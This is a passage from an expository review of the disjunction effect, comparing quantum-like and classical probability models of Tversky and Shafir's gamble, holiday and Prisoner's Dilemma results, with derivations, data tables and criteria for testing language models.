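They also prove that no stricter test is possible with these three averages alone. Whenever the rates satisfy the law, a population in which everyone follows the principle could produce them. For example, Tversky and Shafir's rates of 69%, 59% and 36% could come from a population in which 36% always accept, 33% accept only after a win, 23% accept only after a loss and 8% never accept. But satisfying the law doesn't show that people followed the principle, as the example with 50% in every condition makes clear.

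When the unknown rate is below the lower limit, the gap between them is the minimum share of people whose choices are a violation. In the example of 90% and 80%, the lower limit is 70%, so an unknown rate of 60% would mean that at least 10% of people accept after both outcomes but refuse when they don't know the outcome.

The law is a weak test when the known rates are moderate. If both are 60%, the unknown rate can be anything from 20% to 100% without violating it. To detect violations, an experimenter needs a question that nearly everyone accepts in both known conditions, or that nearly everyone refuses in both.

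### What the averages prove

The gamble and the holiday satisfy the disjunction law easily, but the original Prisoner's Dilemma does not. The table also includes four later Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* (Moreira and Wichert, 2016) provides the figures for three of them, including one by Hristova and Grinberg. The Prisoner's Dilemma figures are rates of competing, and the first column is for an opponent who has competed.

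| Experiment | First known rate | Second known rate | Unknown rate | Lower limit | Consistent with the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, Tversky and Shafir | 69% | 59% | 36% | 28% | Yes |
| Holiday, Tversky and Shafir | 54% | 57% | 32% | 11% | Yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% | 81% | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Busemeyer and colleagues | 91% | 84% | 66% | 75% | No |
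| Prisoner's Dilemma, Hristova and Grinberg | 97% | 93% | 88% | 90% | No, by 2 points |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Li and Taplin | 82% | 77% | 72% | 59% | Yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Croson | 67% | 32% | 30% | 0% | Yes |

Moreira and Wichert say that all five Prisoner's Dilemma results violate the law of total probability, because the unknown rate in each is below both known rates. Only three are inconsistent with the disjunction law. Hristova and Grinberg's result misses the limit by so little that chance could explain it.

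The gamble averages are even weaker evidence of a violation. Surov, Pilkevich and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition*, list eleven sets of results from four research groups. In six of them, the rate when the outcome is unknown is below both rates when it is known, but all eleven are consistent with the disjunction law. Surov and colleagues argue that a model needs a quantum interference term to fit these results. But each set's averages could also come from a population in which everyone follows the sure-thing principle.

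One of the eleven comes from a version of Tversky and Shafir's experiment in which people saw all three questions on the same page. They accepted 71% of the time after a win, 56% after a loss and 84% when they did not know the outcome. The last rate can be higher than the other two without any violation if many of the people who would accept after only one outcome also accept when they don't know.

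The gap in Shafir and Tversky's Prisoner's Dilemma is much larger, at 18 percentage points. This is a minimum, and it is consistent with their finding of a full reversal in about 25% of cases. However, the disjunction law depends on the same proviso as the sure-thing principle, and players who take their own choice as a sign of the opponent's do not meet Jeffrey's version of it. A violation is therefore hardest to interpret in this task, even though the averages show it most clearly here.

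There is a further complication. The law concerns shares of people, whereas the Prisoner's Dilemma rates are shares of trials, because each player played several games. The law still works if each set of three answers from one player, with the same payoffs, counts as a separate case. This requires several assumptions:

- Every player and every set of payoffs must contribute equally to the three conditions. Otherwise the rates describe different mixtures of cases.
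- A player's preferences about a given game must stay the same while they answer its three versions, so players must not learn to compete as they go along.
- Each answer must reflect a preference and not a random slip. Slips are most likely to matter when the known rates are close to 100%, because the law then leaves little room for them.

Even if these assumptions hold, an 18-point gap means that at least 18% of cases broke the principle, not 18% of people, because a few players could be responsible for many of the cases. Pooling also makes the result look more certain than it is, because several answers from one player carry less information than the same number from different players. In the experiment by Busemeyer and colleagues, the 9-point gap is about three times its standard error if all 528 answers in each condition are independent. But each student gave six of those answers, so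 the true margin of error may be larger.

The average of Li and Taplin's seven experiments satisfies the law, but this doesn't show that each experiment did, because averaging can hide violations. Averaging cannot create them, so if all seven satisfied the law, the average must too.

### Criteria for a language model

The criteria below extend Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's reasoning about people to language models and do not come from a published source. They apply when the experimenter asks each version of the question many times, always in a new conversation. As with answers from separate groups of people, a reply in one condition can't be paired with any particular reply in another, so it makes no sense to count full reversals as Tversky and Shafir did.

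Suppose first that each reply is like the answer of a new person, with preferences that are fixed before the choice but may differ between replies. One reply might reflect caution and another a preference for trying to recover a loss. The two-type example then applies directly, so a low acceptance rate when the outcome is unknown doesn't prove a violation. The right test is the disjunction law. A model that accepts 69% of the time after a win and 59% after a loss could accept as little as 28% of the time when the outcome is unknown without breaking the principle in any reply.

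Suppose instead that the model has one fixed set of preferences and chooses with some randomness. It values each option by its expected utility, and the more it prefers an option, the more likely it is to choose it. When the outcome is unknown, the advantage of accepting is a weighted average of its advantage after a win and its advantage after a loss. The probability of accepting must therefore be between the probabilities for a known win and a known loss.

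A common model of the randomness makes the logarithm of the odds of accepting proportional to the difference in utility. An acceptance rate of 69% corresponds to log odds of 0.80, and a rate of 59% to 0.36. If a win and a loss are equally likely, the log odds in the unknown condition are the average, 0.58, which gives an acceptance rate of about 64%. A rate of 36% would clearly violate this model, even though it satisfies the disjunction law.

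This stricter test works only if the model's choices are equally random in all three conditions. If they are more random when the outcome is unknown, the acceptance rate will move towards 50% and could fall below both known rates without any change in the model's preferences. But extra randomness can't take the rate below 50% if accepting is the better option after both outcomes. The strongest evidence would therefore come from a model that accepts more than half the time in both known conditions and less than half the time in the unknown one. Tversky and Shafir described the effect similarly, as a majority accepting in each known condition and refusing in the unknown one.

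A bias toward a particular label or position would also spoil this test, because a model with no preference between the options would no longer choose each half the time. Using every combination of label and position equally often in each condition would largely fix this, if the bias is the same size in either direction.

The fixed-preference test suits a model that answers immediately with a single token, because there is no earlier step at which its preferences could come to differ between replies. But the test relies on the assumption that the model's probabilities behave like those of an expected-utility chooser, so a failure could mean either that the model violates the sure-thing principle or that this assumption is false.

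The disjunction law is the safer test for a model that reasons before answering, because its written reasoning differs from reply to reply and may commit it to a different attitude to risk each time. If the experimenter asks the model to play many different people, it is better to sample each character repeatedly in all three conditions and compare the rates within each character. Averaging over the characters first would bring back the problem of the two types of gambler.

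No such assumptions are needed if a model always gives the same answer within each condition. If it always accepts after a win and always accepts after a loss, both tests require it to always accept when the outcome is unknown, so consistent refusal is a violation. If it always accepts after one outcome and always refuses after the other, the principle allows either answer. The experimenter should check for this consistency at an ordinary temperature, because any model would appear consistent at temperature 0.

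## How quantum-like models produce the effect

Quantum-like models explain the disjunction effect by adding an interference term to the classical weighted average. If this term is negative, the acceptance rate in the unknown condition can fall below both known rates. The standard model can match the original results for the gamble and the holiday, but not for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it allows very little interference when both known rates are high. A model that matches the Prisoner's Dilemma result must drop one of the standard assumptions or take the size of the interference term from a separate rule.

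### State vectors and probabilities

Classical probability theory represents an event as a set of possible cases, while quantum probability theory uses directions in space. An arrow of length 1, called a state vector, represents the chooser's state of mind before the decision, as Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues explain in *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*. In the simplest case, each possible answer to a question is a direction at right angles to the others.

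The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's direction. The projection is like the shadow a stick casts on the ground when the light is directly overhead. If the arrow is 30° from "accept", its projection onto "accept" has a length of about 0.87, so the probability of accepting is about 0.87², or 75%. Its projection onto "refuse" has a length of 0.5, so the probability of refusing is 25%. By Pythagoras's theorem, the two probabilities always add up to 100%.

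Quantum-like models calculate probabilities by squaring the size of numbers called amplitudes. Unlike a probability, an amplitude can be negative. It can also be a complex number, which has a size and a direction, called its phase. When an answer can come about in two ways, the theory adds the two amplitudes and then squares the size of the total. Amplitudes of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1 and give a probability of 1, whereas 0.5 and −0.5 cancel and give 0. Squaring before adding would give 0.5 in both cases, and the difference between the two methods' results is called interference.

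Amplitudes can interfere when the state vector is a superposition, a sum of the vectors for several possibilities. Busemeyer and colleagues give the example of someone who tends to believe both that a defendant is surely guilty and that they are surely not guilty. They distinguish this from believing the defendant is moderately guilty.

### The standard model

For the gamble, the model has one vector for a known win and another for a known loss. The two are at right angles, because someone who knows that they won gives no probability to having lost. For the unknown condition, the model adds them and divides by √2, which brings the length back to 1:

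unknown vector = (win vector + loss vector) / √2

This gives a win and a loss each a probability of one half. "Accept" can be a single direction or a larger region, such as a plane. Projecting a vector onto this direction or region gives the vector's accept part, and the squared length of that part is the acceptance rate.

Tversky and Shafir's known rates of 69% and 59% give accept parts with lengths of √0.69 = 0.83 and √0.59 = 0.77. The accept part of the unknown vector is their sum divided by √2, and its length depends on the angle between them. At right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives exactly the classical average. If they point in partly opposite directions, they partly cancel and the rate is lower. With *W*, *L* and *U* as in the disjunction law, and θ for the angle:

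*U* = (*W* + *L*) / 2 + √(*W* × *L*) × cos θ

The last term is the interference term. For accepting the gamble, the classical average is 0.64 and the observed rate was 0.36, so the interference term must be −0.28, which corresponds to an angle of about 116°. For refusing, the average is 0.36 and the observed rate was 0.64, so the interference term is +0.28. The two terms always cancel because the probabilities of accepting and refusing must add up to 1.

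So far this only describes the data, since the angle comes from the same rate the model is meant to explain. Surov and colleagues say that researchers commonly stop at this step, which leaves the model unable to predict anything. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* similarly criticizes quantum models from within the field for introducing extra parameters that researchers can fit to the data without explaining them.

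The model also needs more than two dimensions. In two dimensions, with one direction for "accept", the acceptance rates after a known win and a known loss always add up to 100%. For example, if the win vector is 30° from "accept", the loss vector is 60° from it, and the rates are 75% and 25%. But the observed rates for the gamble add up to 128%. Pothos and Busemeyer (2009), in *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory*, reject a two-dimensional model of the Prisoner's Dilemma for this reason.

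### A new concept for the unknown case

*A Quantum-Conceptual Explanation of Violations of Expected Utility in Economics* (Aerts, Broekaert and colleagues, 2010) models the holiday problem in three dimensions. The vector for passing the exam is (0.735, 0, 0.678). The vector for failing is (0.605, 0.451, −0.656), with a phase of about 122° applied to all three numbers. "Buy" is the plane formed by the first two dimensions, so squaring and adding the first two numbers in each vector gives the observed buying rates of 54% for students who passed and 57% for those who failed. Adding the interference term of −0.235 to the average of these rates, 0.555, gives the observed 32% for students who didn't know their result. With the same vectors, a phase of 0° would give almost 100%, and a phase of 180° would give 11%.

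Aerts and colleagues attribute the interference to two layers of human thought, described in *Quantum Structure in Cognition* (Aerts, 2008). One layer follows classical logic and treats "passed or failed" as a combination of two possibilities, while the other treats it as a new concept with its own associations. On this view, waiting for an exam result is a situation in its own right, and a holiday may suit it less well than it suits either passing or failing.

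The main evidence for this idea comes from how people classify things. In one set of ratings, an ashtray scored 0.7 as a home furnishing and 0.3 as furniture, but only 0.25 as "home furnishings or furniture". An olive scored 0.5 as a fruit, 0.1 as a vegetable and 0.8 as "fruits or vegetables". Aerts and colleagues suggest that people see an olive as typical of things that might be either a fruit or a vegetable. Interference can therefore raise a rating as well as lower it. This flexibility weakens the account as an explanation of the disjunction effect, because the mathematics does not determine in advance whether an unknown exam result will make a holiday more or less attractive.

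### Beliefs that change with intentions

Pothos and Busemeyer instead model how a choice develops over time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their state vector has four numbers, called amplitudes, one for each combination of what the player believes the opponent will do and what the player intends to do. For a player with no information about the opponent's choice, all four amplitudes start at one half. When the player learns that the opponent has competed, the model sets the amplitudes for the two combinations in which the opponent cooperates to zero and rescales the other two. The vector then rotates as the player thinks.

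The payoffs and cognitive dissonance drive the rotation. The payoffs turn it towards competing. Cognitive dissonance is people's tendency to bring their beliefs into line with their actions, so a player comes to expect the other player to make the same choice they intend to make. In the gamble, planning to play again makes people more likely to believe that they won.

The payoffs alone produce no interference, because they change what the player intends but not what the player believes about the opponent. The "compete" parts of the vectors for the two known conditions therefore stay at right angles, and the rate of competing in the unknown condition is the plain average of the rates in the known ones. If intentions can also change beliefs, the two parts can overlap and partly cancel.

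The same rotation applies in all three conditions, so even a player who has been told that the opponent competed moves partly towards believing that the opponent cooperated. This shift is less plausible for a player who knows the opponent's choice than for one who is guessing.

The model has two adjustable parameters, one for each influence, which Pothos and Busemeyer fitted separately for each task. For the gamble, the fitted rates were 68%, 58% and 37%, each within 1 point of the observed rate. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they fitted the average of four experiments, in which players competed 84% of the time when they knew the opponent had competed (fitted rate 81%), 66% when they knew the opponent had cooperated (65%) and 55% when they did not know (57%). An earlier version by Busemeyer and colleagues used four parameters to fit three rates, so its exact match to the gamble results is weak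 evidence for the model.

Timing offers a better test. In this model, choice probabilities rise and fall in cycles. Pothos and Busemeyer assume that people decide near the first peak, at roughly two seconds. Interference appears only after about 1.5 seconds, so people who must answer within about a second should show no disjunction effect. Busemeyer and colleagues also suggested testing the model by changing the payoffs and telling players how likely each move was. In 2006, they acknowledged that they did not have enough data for a rigorous test.

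### The limit on interference

If the two known vectors are at right angles and develop in the same way, interference can lower the rate only by a limited amount. The general derivation below is not from a published source, but it agrees with the condition Aerts and colleagues give for their three-dimensional model.

The limit is easiest to see with cooperation, the option that people rarely choose. Shafir and Tversky found cooperation rates of 3% and 16% when players knew the opponent's move, which give "cooperate" parts with lengths of √0.03 = 0.17 and √0.16 = 0.40. Even if these parts point in the same direction, their combined length is only 0.57. Dividing by √2 and squaring gives 0.16. Under the model, at most 16% of players would cooperate when they don't know the opponent's move, but 37% did.

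This assumes that the player gives the opponent's two moves equal weight. Suppose instead that the weights are *p* and 1 − *p*, and that the two known cooperation rates are *r* and *s*. The cooperation rate in the unknown condition is then at most

(√(*p* × *r*) + √((1 − *p*) × *s*))²

This can never exceed *r* + *s*, because *r* + *s* minus this quantity equals (√((1 − *p*) × *r*) − √(*p* × *s*))², and a square cannot be negative. Whatever the weights, at most 3% + 16% = 19% of players cooperate and at least 81% compete, so the model cannot produce the observed rate of 63%.

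The same reasoning gives *U* ≥ *W* + *L* − 1 for any acceptance rates, and *U* ≤ *W* + *L* when applied to the accept parts. The model can reach either of these limits, which are those of the disjunction law, with suitable weights and phases. It therefore allows exactly the same averages as a population in which everyone obeys the sure-thing principle. The original Prisoner's Dilemma averages fall outside these limits, so they show a violation of the principle and the standard model can't produce them.

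Rotation over time does not help produce the effect, because it preserves lengths and angles, and the rotated vector for the unknown condition is still the sum of the rotated vectors for the known conditions. Differences between people do not help either, because a limit that holds for each person also holds for their average.

The formula that Aerts and colleagues use to find the phase confirms the result, because for the original Prisoner's Dilemma it requires an angle with a cosine of −3.97, and no cosine can be below −1. The published fits also stay within the limit. In the table, each set of rates lists the two known conditions first and the unknown condition last.

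| Data | Observed rates | Lowest unknown rate allowed by the observed known rates | Fitted rates | Lowest unknown rate allowed by the fitted known rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, Tversky and Shafir | 69%, 59%, 36% | 28% | 68%, 58%, 37% (Pothos and Busemeyer) | 26% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, average of four experiments | 84%, 66%, 55% | 50% | 81%, 65%, 57% (Pothos and Busemeyer) | 46% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Busemeyer and colleagues | 91%, 84%, 66% | 75% | 88%, 81%, 69% (Busemeyer and colleagues) | 69% |
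| Prisoner's Dilemma, Shafir and Tversky | 97%, 84%, 63% | 81% | None | None |

Busemeyer and colleagues describe their fit as accurate, but its unknown rate is the lowest the model allows. The observed unknown rate is 9 points below the limit implied by the observed known rates. The fit closes this gap by lowering each known rate by 3 points and raising the unknown rate by 3. Pothos and Busemeyer do not reach the limit because they fitted an average that includes Croson's much lower rates.

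### Ways round the limit

One way around this is to let the vectors for the two known moves overlap. But to match the original Prisoner's Dilemma results with equal weights, a player who had been told that the opponent competed would still have to assign a probability of at least 31% to the opponent having cooperated. That might describe a player who distrusts the experimenter, but not one who knows the opponent's move.

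A model can also use a different process in each condition. *Quantum stochastic walks on networks for decision-making*, by Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo (2016), treats the chooser as an open system, one that interacts with its surroundings. The model's choice probabilities settle into a single stable pattern instead of oscillating. Because that pattern doesn't depend on the starting vector, information about the opponent can affect it only by changing the process. Changing the process removes the limit, which outside influences alone would not do if they were the same in all three conditions. But it also gives the model extra freedom, so a researcher who gives the unknown condition its own process needs a reason for choosing that process other than the rate it produces.

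Aerts and colleagues extend their model to data that three dimensions can't fit by using Fock space, a structure from quantum field theory, to combine the conceptual layer with the classical one. This is unlikely to help with the Prisoner's Dilemma, because under classical logic "A or B" is at least as probable as either A or B alone. Averaging in the classical layer would therefore raise the model's competition rate, which has to be lower to fit the data.

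Applying the interference formula to only one option makes the limit easy to miss. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, an angle of about 108° gives the observed 63% rate of competing. But no angle can raise the cooperation rate above 16%, so the two probabilities would add up to at most 79% instead of 100%.

### Fixing the correction in advance

A quantum-like model would be more convincing if it set the interference term before anyone saw the rate in the unknown condition. Surov and colleagues tried to do this by looking for a constant angle. They calculated the angle for ten earlier sets of gamble results and excluded four because the experiments differed too much in design. The other six had an average angle of 107°, with a standard deviation of 7°. They then applied this average to their own experiment with 85 students in Saint Petersburg. Combined with the rates in the two known conditions,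 it predicted a rate of 19%, give or take 3 points, in the unknown condition. The observed rate was 17%.

This was a real prediction, but the angle is less stable than it looks. For Tversky and Shafir's main gamble experiment, which contributed to the average, 107° predicts an acceptance rate of 45%, but the observed rate was 36%. For stakes of $200 and $100, the later and much larger experiment by Broekaert and colleagues gives angles of about 90° when people saw the known versions first and 82° when they saw the unknown version first. Both are well outside the proposed range, and an angle of 82° means that interference raised the acceptance rate.

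Yukalov and Sornette (2011), in *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement*, fix the size of the interference term at 0.25. They call this the quarter law. Their formula for the term multiplies 2 by the cosine of an angle and by the square root of a product of four probabilities. Knowing nothing else, they assume that the cosine's size is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so they give it its average value of one half. They do the same for each of the four probabilities:

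2 × 1/2 × √(1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/4

The figure of 0.25 depends on averaging each part of the formula before combining them. Averaging the whole formula instead, with a win and a loss equally likely, gives about 0.22. Yukalov and Sornette also derive 0.25 by taking the midpoint between no interference and an average of one half. Neither argument uses data about people, so 0.25 is better seen as a rough guess than as a law of behaviour.

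The guess works well for the three original tasks. In *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence*, Yukalov (2023) subtracts 0.25 from the average of the known rates to predict rates of 0.39 for the gamble, 0.31 for the holiday and 0.65 for competing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The observed rates were 0.36, 0.32 and 0.63.

Yukalov and Sornette's prediction for the Prisoner's Dilemma falls below the limit only because it uses a typical value for the interference term instead of calculating it from their formula. Given the cooperation rates observed when the other player's choice is known, the formula allows an interference term of at most 0.07. To match the cooperation rate observed when that choice is unknown, the cosine in the formula would have to be 3.97, and a cosine cannot exceed 1.

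The model also needs a reason for the sign of the correction. For the gamble and the holiday, Yukalov and Sornette use uncertainty aversion. People are less willing to act when they don't know something relevant, so the correction lowers the chance of accepting or buying. It is not clear how to apply that rule to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating and competing are both actions, so Yukalov relies there on a different principle, a "propensity for cooperation". Both principles are plausible, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the correction has to be negative, since adding 0.25 to an average of 0.905 would give a probability above 1. But no single rule fixed the sign for all three tasks, and Tversky and Shafir had published the results long before the signs were chosen.

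Yukalov and Sornette criticise the reason-based account because one can always invent a reason for either choice. Their own theory is open to a similar objection if they can introduce a new principle for a new task. To answer it, they would need to predict, before an experiment, which option uncertainty will make more likely to be chosen.

Later gamble experiments provide a fairer test, because the task is the same and uncertainty aversion determines the sign of the correction. The table shows the results of applying the fixed correction to some of them. The figures for Broekaert and colleagues are again for stakes of $200 and $100.

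| Gamble experiment | Average of the known rates | Prediction for the unknown rate | Observed unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 64% | 39% | 36% |
| Kuhberger and colleagues, original stakes | 53.5% | 28.5% | 47% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55.5% | 30.5% | 38% |
| Surov and colleagues | 27% | 2% | 17% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known versions first | 66.5% | 41.5% | 67% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown version first | 61.5% | 36.5% | 70% |

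The prediction is too low in every later experiment, by 7.5 to 33.5 percentage points, and in the last two the correction has the wrong sign. Yukalov and Sornette present 0.25 as a typical value for a population, so some variation would be consistent with their model, but random variation should produce errors in both directions.

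## Classical models of the effect and how they compare

Classical probability can describe the disjunction effect if the model allows people to act differently when they are unsure. Some classical models allow this so freely that they could fit any result, so their success explains little. In the largest direct comparison, a quantum-like model fitted the data far better than two classical ones, but neither classical model could produce the effect with any parameters. A different classical model later outperformed a quantum-like one on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both comparisons, the researchers judged the models on the data they had used to fit them.

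### Irrational choices and classical probability

Classical probability can describe choices that violate the sure-thing principle. For example, a gambler who always bets again after learning they won or lost, but never bets again without knowing the result, violates the principle. A classical model needs only three probabilities of betting again to describe this behaviour: 1 after a known win, 1 after a known loss and 0 when the result is unknown.

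A quantum-like model can also describe people who obey the sure-thing principle. Broekaert and colleagues found no evidence that people in their data violated the principle, yet a quantum-like model fit the data best. A good fit from such a model therefore doesn't show that people were irrational. It also takes more than irrational choices to show that a model has to be quantum-like.

Classical models fail to explain the disjunction effect only if they also assume that people who don't know the opponent's move choose as if they were certain of it. Busemeyer and colleagues rejected the possibility of a third, confused state of mind because guessing can't push a rate below 50%. But classical probability also allows confused people to favor one option for their own reasons instead of guessing.

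### A group with ambiguous expectations

In *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, Nasu and Maruyama develop a model in which players can be unsure of their opponent's move. Each player has an expectation between 0 and 1, where 0 means certainty that the opponent will cooperate and 1 means certainty that the opponent will compete. The model groups players by expectation. The usual classical model is the special case in which every player is certain of one move or the other. The experiments measured how often players compete when they know the opponent's move, but not how often players with expectations in between would compete.

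Suppose that 10% of players are certain the opponent will compete, 10% are certain the opponent will cooperate, and 80% are unsure. If the certain players behave like Shafir and Tversky's informed players, and the unsure ones compete 56% of the time, the overall rate is:

0.1 × 97% + 0.1 × 84% + 0.8 × 56% = 63%

This matches the observed rate and obeys the law of total probability, because every player belongs to exactly one group.

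Nasu and Maruyama prove that three groups are enough to match any three rates strictly between 0% and 100%. The proof makes the two certain groups equally small and then solves for the rate among the unsure players. If *t* is the share of players in each certain group, *D* and *C* are the rates when the opponent is known to compete and to cooperate, and *U* is the unknown rate, then:

rate among the unsure = (*U* − *t* × (*D* + *C*)) / (1 − 2*t*)

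If *t* is small enough, the answer is always between 0 and 1. For the original Prisoner's Dilemma, very different groups give the same overall rate of 63%:

| Share certain of each move | Share unsure | Competition rate among the unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 62% |
| 10% | 80% | 56% |
| 20% | 60% | 45% |
| 30% | 40% | 22% |

The three observed rates can't show which row is right. The first row does little more than restate the observed rate at which players compete when they don't know the opponent's move. The model could have matched a rate of 5% or 99% just as well, so matching 63% is no evidence for it. The theorem does establish the narrower point that the three rates do not refute classical probability.

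The model also doesn't explain why players who are unsure of their opponent's move compete less than players who are certain of it, whichever move it is. With the payoffs from Shafir and Tversky's game, a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to compete or cooperate can expect 57.5 from competing and 50 from cooperating. Someone who only wanted the higher payoff would compete. The model can include people who cooperate, but explaining their choice requires a psychological account, such as a lack of clear reasons or quasi-magical thinking.

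Nasu and Maruyama also prove that their classical model can match any three rates, strictly between 0% and 100%, that a standard quantum-like model can produce. The standard quantum-like model can't match every set of rates that theirs can, because its interference is limited, and it can't reach the original 63%. For these three rates, the classical model is therefore more flexible, which makes it easier to fit but harder to test.

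The models also represent uncertainty differently. In the classical model, each player has a definite expectation whether or not anyone asks about it. In the quantum-like model, a player need not have settled on "compete" or "cooperate" before being asked. Researchers could test the classical account by measuring expectations and checking how often the unsure players compete, but asking people for a prediction can change the choice that follows. An experimenter can avoid this problem with a language model by asking for the prediction in a separate conversation, although the answer may not reflect whatever produces the model's choice.

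### Markov models

A Markov model describes how probability moves between states over time when each step depends only on the current state. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual version uses the same four combinations of belief and intention as Pothos and Busemeyer's quantum-like model. The probability that starts in one state moves independently of the probability that starts in another, so a half-and-half mixture of two starting points leads to a half-and-half mixture of their results. If the same process operates in all three conditions, the rate in the unknown condition must therefore be a weighted average of the rates in the two known conditions.

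Moreira and Wichert conclude that no choice of parameters allows a classical Markov model to produce the disjunction effect. That is right if the process is the same in every condition, but a model can also let the process depend on what the player knows. Xin, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *A More Realistic Markov Process Model for Explaining the Disjunction Effect*, built a model of this kind. They kept Pothos and Busemeyer's two influences, payoffs and cognitive dissonance, but changed how they work:

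- Players who know the opponent's move can change only their intention. Players who don't know it can also change their belief.
- Dissonance counts for more when a player is more uncertain. Xin and colleagues measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, which starts at 1 bit when the player knows the opponent's move and 2 bits when the player does not. Under their formula, payoffs start with about 15% of the total weight in the known conditions and about 1% in the unknown one.
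- Players decide once the probabilities stop changing, and not at a fixed time.

When the opponent's move is unknown, dissonance pushes players towards the two states in which belief and intention match. One of these is mutual cooperation, so the competition rate falls. The payoffs can lower it further, because the model lets an uninformed player compare all four outcomes, and mutual cooperation pays 75 while mutual competition pays 30. A real player controls only one of the two moves, so this comparison resembles a classical version of quasi-magical thinking.

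Xin and colleagues also object that dissonance can shift an informed player's beliefs too far in the older models. With parameter values from earlier work, both the quantum-like model and the older Markov model imply that a player who knows the opponent competed has a 50% probability of believing that the opponent cooperated, because of dissonance alone.

They also object, less convincingly, that in the quantum-like model, payoffs make a move from a worse state to a better one no more likely than the reverse. This is true for a player who starts with a settled intention, but the model starts players undecided, and from there the payoffs do make them more likely to compete.

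### Bayesian networks with hidden variables

A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The simplest network for the Prisoner's Dilemma has one arrow, from the opponent's move to the player's choice. When the opponent's move is unknown, the network averages the player's choice probabilities over the two possible moves, so it can't produce the disjunction effect.

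Adding hidden variables, such as unobserved types of player, removes this restriction. According to Nasu and Maruyama, Moreira and Wichert showed in 2018 that classical networks with hidden variables can match the Prisoner's Dilemma results. But the hidden structure became increasingly complex, and no single simple network covered both the known and unknown conditions, so Moreira and Wichert preferred a quantum-like network.

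A very simple classical network covers all three conditions if the arrow starts from what the player knows instead of what the opponent did. Its table would have three rows, with competition rates of 97%, 84% and 63%. But it uses three numbers to fit three rates, so it predicts nothing. The difficulty is finding a classical network that predicts the competition rate in the unknown condition before anyone has measured it.

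Quantum-like models face the same difficulty. In Moreira and Wichert's quantum-like network, the number of interference parameters grows exponentially as the network gets larger. They set these parameters with a rule based on the similarity between vectors, in an attempt to make the model predict choices rather than only describe them.

### Classical models with disturbance

In *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, Tull and Ozawa ask which kinds of data could rule out all classical models. They treat a decision as a process that turns a state of mind into an answer and a new state of mind. Classical and quantum-like models are both special cases of this.

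In the classical models called Bayesian, answering a question doesn't change the underlying state of mind. The order of two questions therefore can't affect the answers, and asking one question can't change the overall pattern of answers to the next. Human data conflict with both predictions, which rules out these models.

Other classical models allow a question to disturb the state of mind. Tull and Ozawa prove that essentially any data from a sequence of decisions can come from such a model. This is possible because the state of mind can include a record of every earlier question and answer. A table can then give the probability of each next answer for each possible record, and nothing restricts the numbers in the table.

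People may answer differently when the order of two questions changes, yet repeat their earlier answer when asked the same question again. Tull and Ozawa note that quantum-like models based on standard measurements can't reproduce both effects together. More general quantum processes can, but so can classical processes with disturbance.

To rule out classical models without restricting disturbance, researchers would need people to make two decisions in parallel. If each answer depends only on its own question and a shared prior state, classical probability limits how strongly the answers can be correlated across different pairs of questions. These limits are called Bell inequalities, and data that violated one would rule out every classical model of this form. The disjunction experiments can't provide this test because each condition involves only one choice. Even with two choices, it would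 be hard to ensure that decisions made in one mind didn't influence each other.

### What makes one explanation better

Because some classical model can always fit the three rates, a better explanation has to do more than match them. Four criteria are useful:

- **Fit.** The model's rates should be close to the observed ones. A common measure is the root mean squared deviation, the square root of the average squared error. For the average of four Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, Pothos and Busemeyer's model missed the three rates by 3, 1 and 2 percentage points, which gives a deviation of about 2.2 points.
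- **Flexibility.** A model should lose credit for being able to fit results that never occur. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter to a measure of poor fit, so a lower score is better.
- **Prediction.** A model fitted to some conditions should predict the results in others.
- **Process.** The steps in the model should correspond to something people do, which researchers can check with evidence such as response times.

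The number of parameters is only a rough guide to a model's flexibility, because two models with the same number can allow very different ranges of results. Xin and colleagues therefore also tried every combination of 100 values of each parameter and recorded how each model ranked the three competition rates. Ignoring ties, three rates can fall in six orders, but Xin and colleagues list only two as observed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both, players compete most often when they know the opponent has competed, and the rate when they don't know the opponent's choice is either the lowest or in the middle. A model that produces only these two orders is more informative than one that produces all six.

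Prediction should carry the most weight, because a flexible model can fit the data well without being right, and researchers can often find a plausible explanation of the process once they know the result.

### Comparisons on the same data

Broekaert and colleagues compared a quantum-like model, a Markov model and a logistic model on the larger of their two gamble experiments. The logistic model calculates the probability of accepting a bet directly from a weighted combination of the value of betting after a win and the value of betting after a loss. In all three models, how attractive a bet is depends on the stakes and the first result, and earlier questions affect later answers.

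The researchers fitted the models separately to the more risk-averse and less risk-averse participants. Each group supplied 30 acceptance rates, one for each combination of three conditions, five levels of stakes and two orders. Every model had nine adjustable parameters, so the BIC penalties were equal and the comparison depended only on *G*, a measure of poor fit.

| Model | *G*, less risk-averse | *G*, more risk-averse | Total |
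|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-like | 18.96 | 23.23 | 42.19 |
| Logistic | 62.15 | 61.00 | 123.15 |
| Markov | 70.96 | 52.77 | 123.73 |

The quantum-like model fit best by a wide margin. If a model were true, chance alone would produce a *G* of roughly 21 in each group (30 rates minus 9 parameters). The quantum-like model comes close to this in both groups, though the figure is only a rough guide because many of the answers came from the same people. This is a good result for a model with nine parameters, given that the data include several levels of stakes and opposite effects of order.

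The classical models could not reproduce the disjunction effect. For people who saw the unknown versions first, the Markov model starts the unknown condition from an even mixture of the win and loss states, so its unknown rate must be the average of the known rates. For people who saw the known versions first, the model uses a weighted mixture, so the unknown rate must lie between the known ones. The quantum-like model can combine the two states with an adjustable phase, which allows interference.

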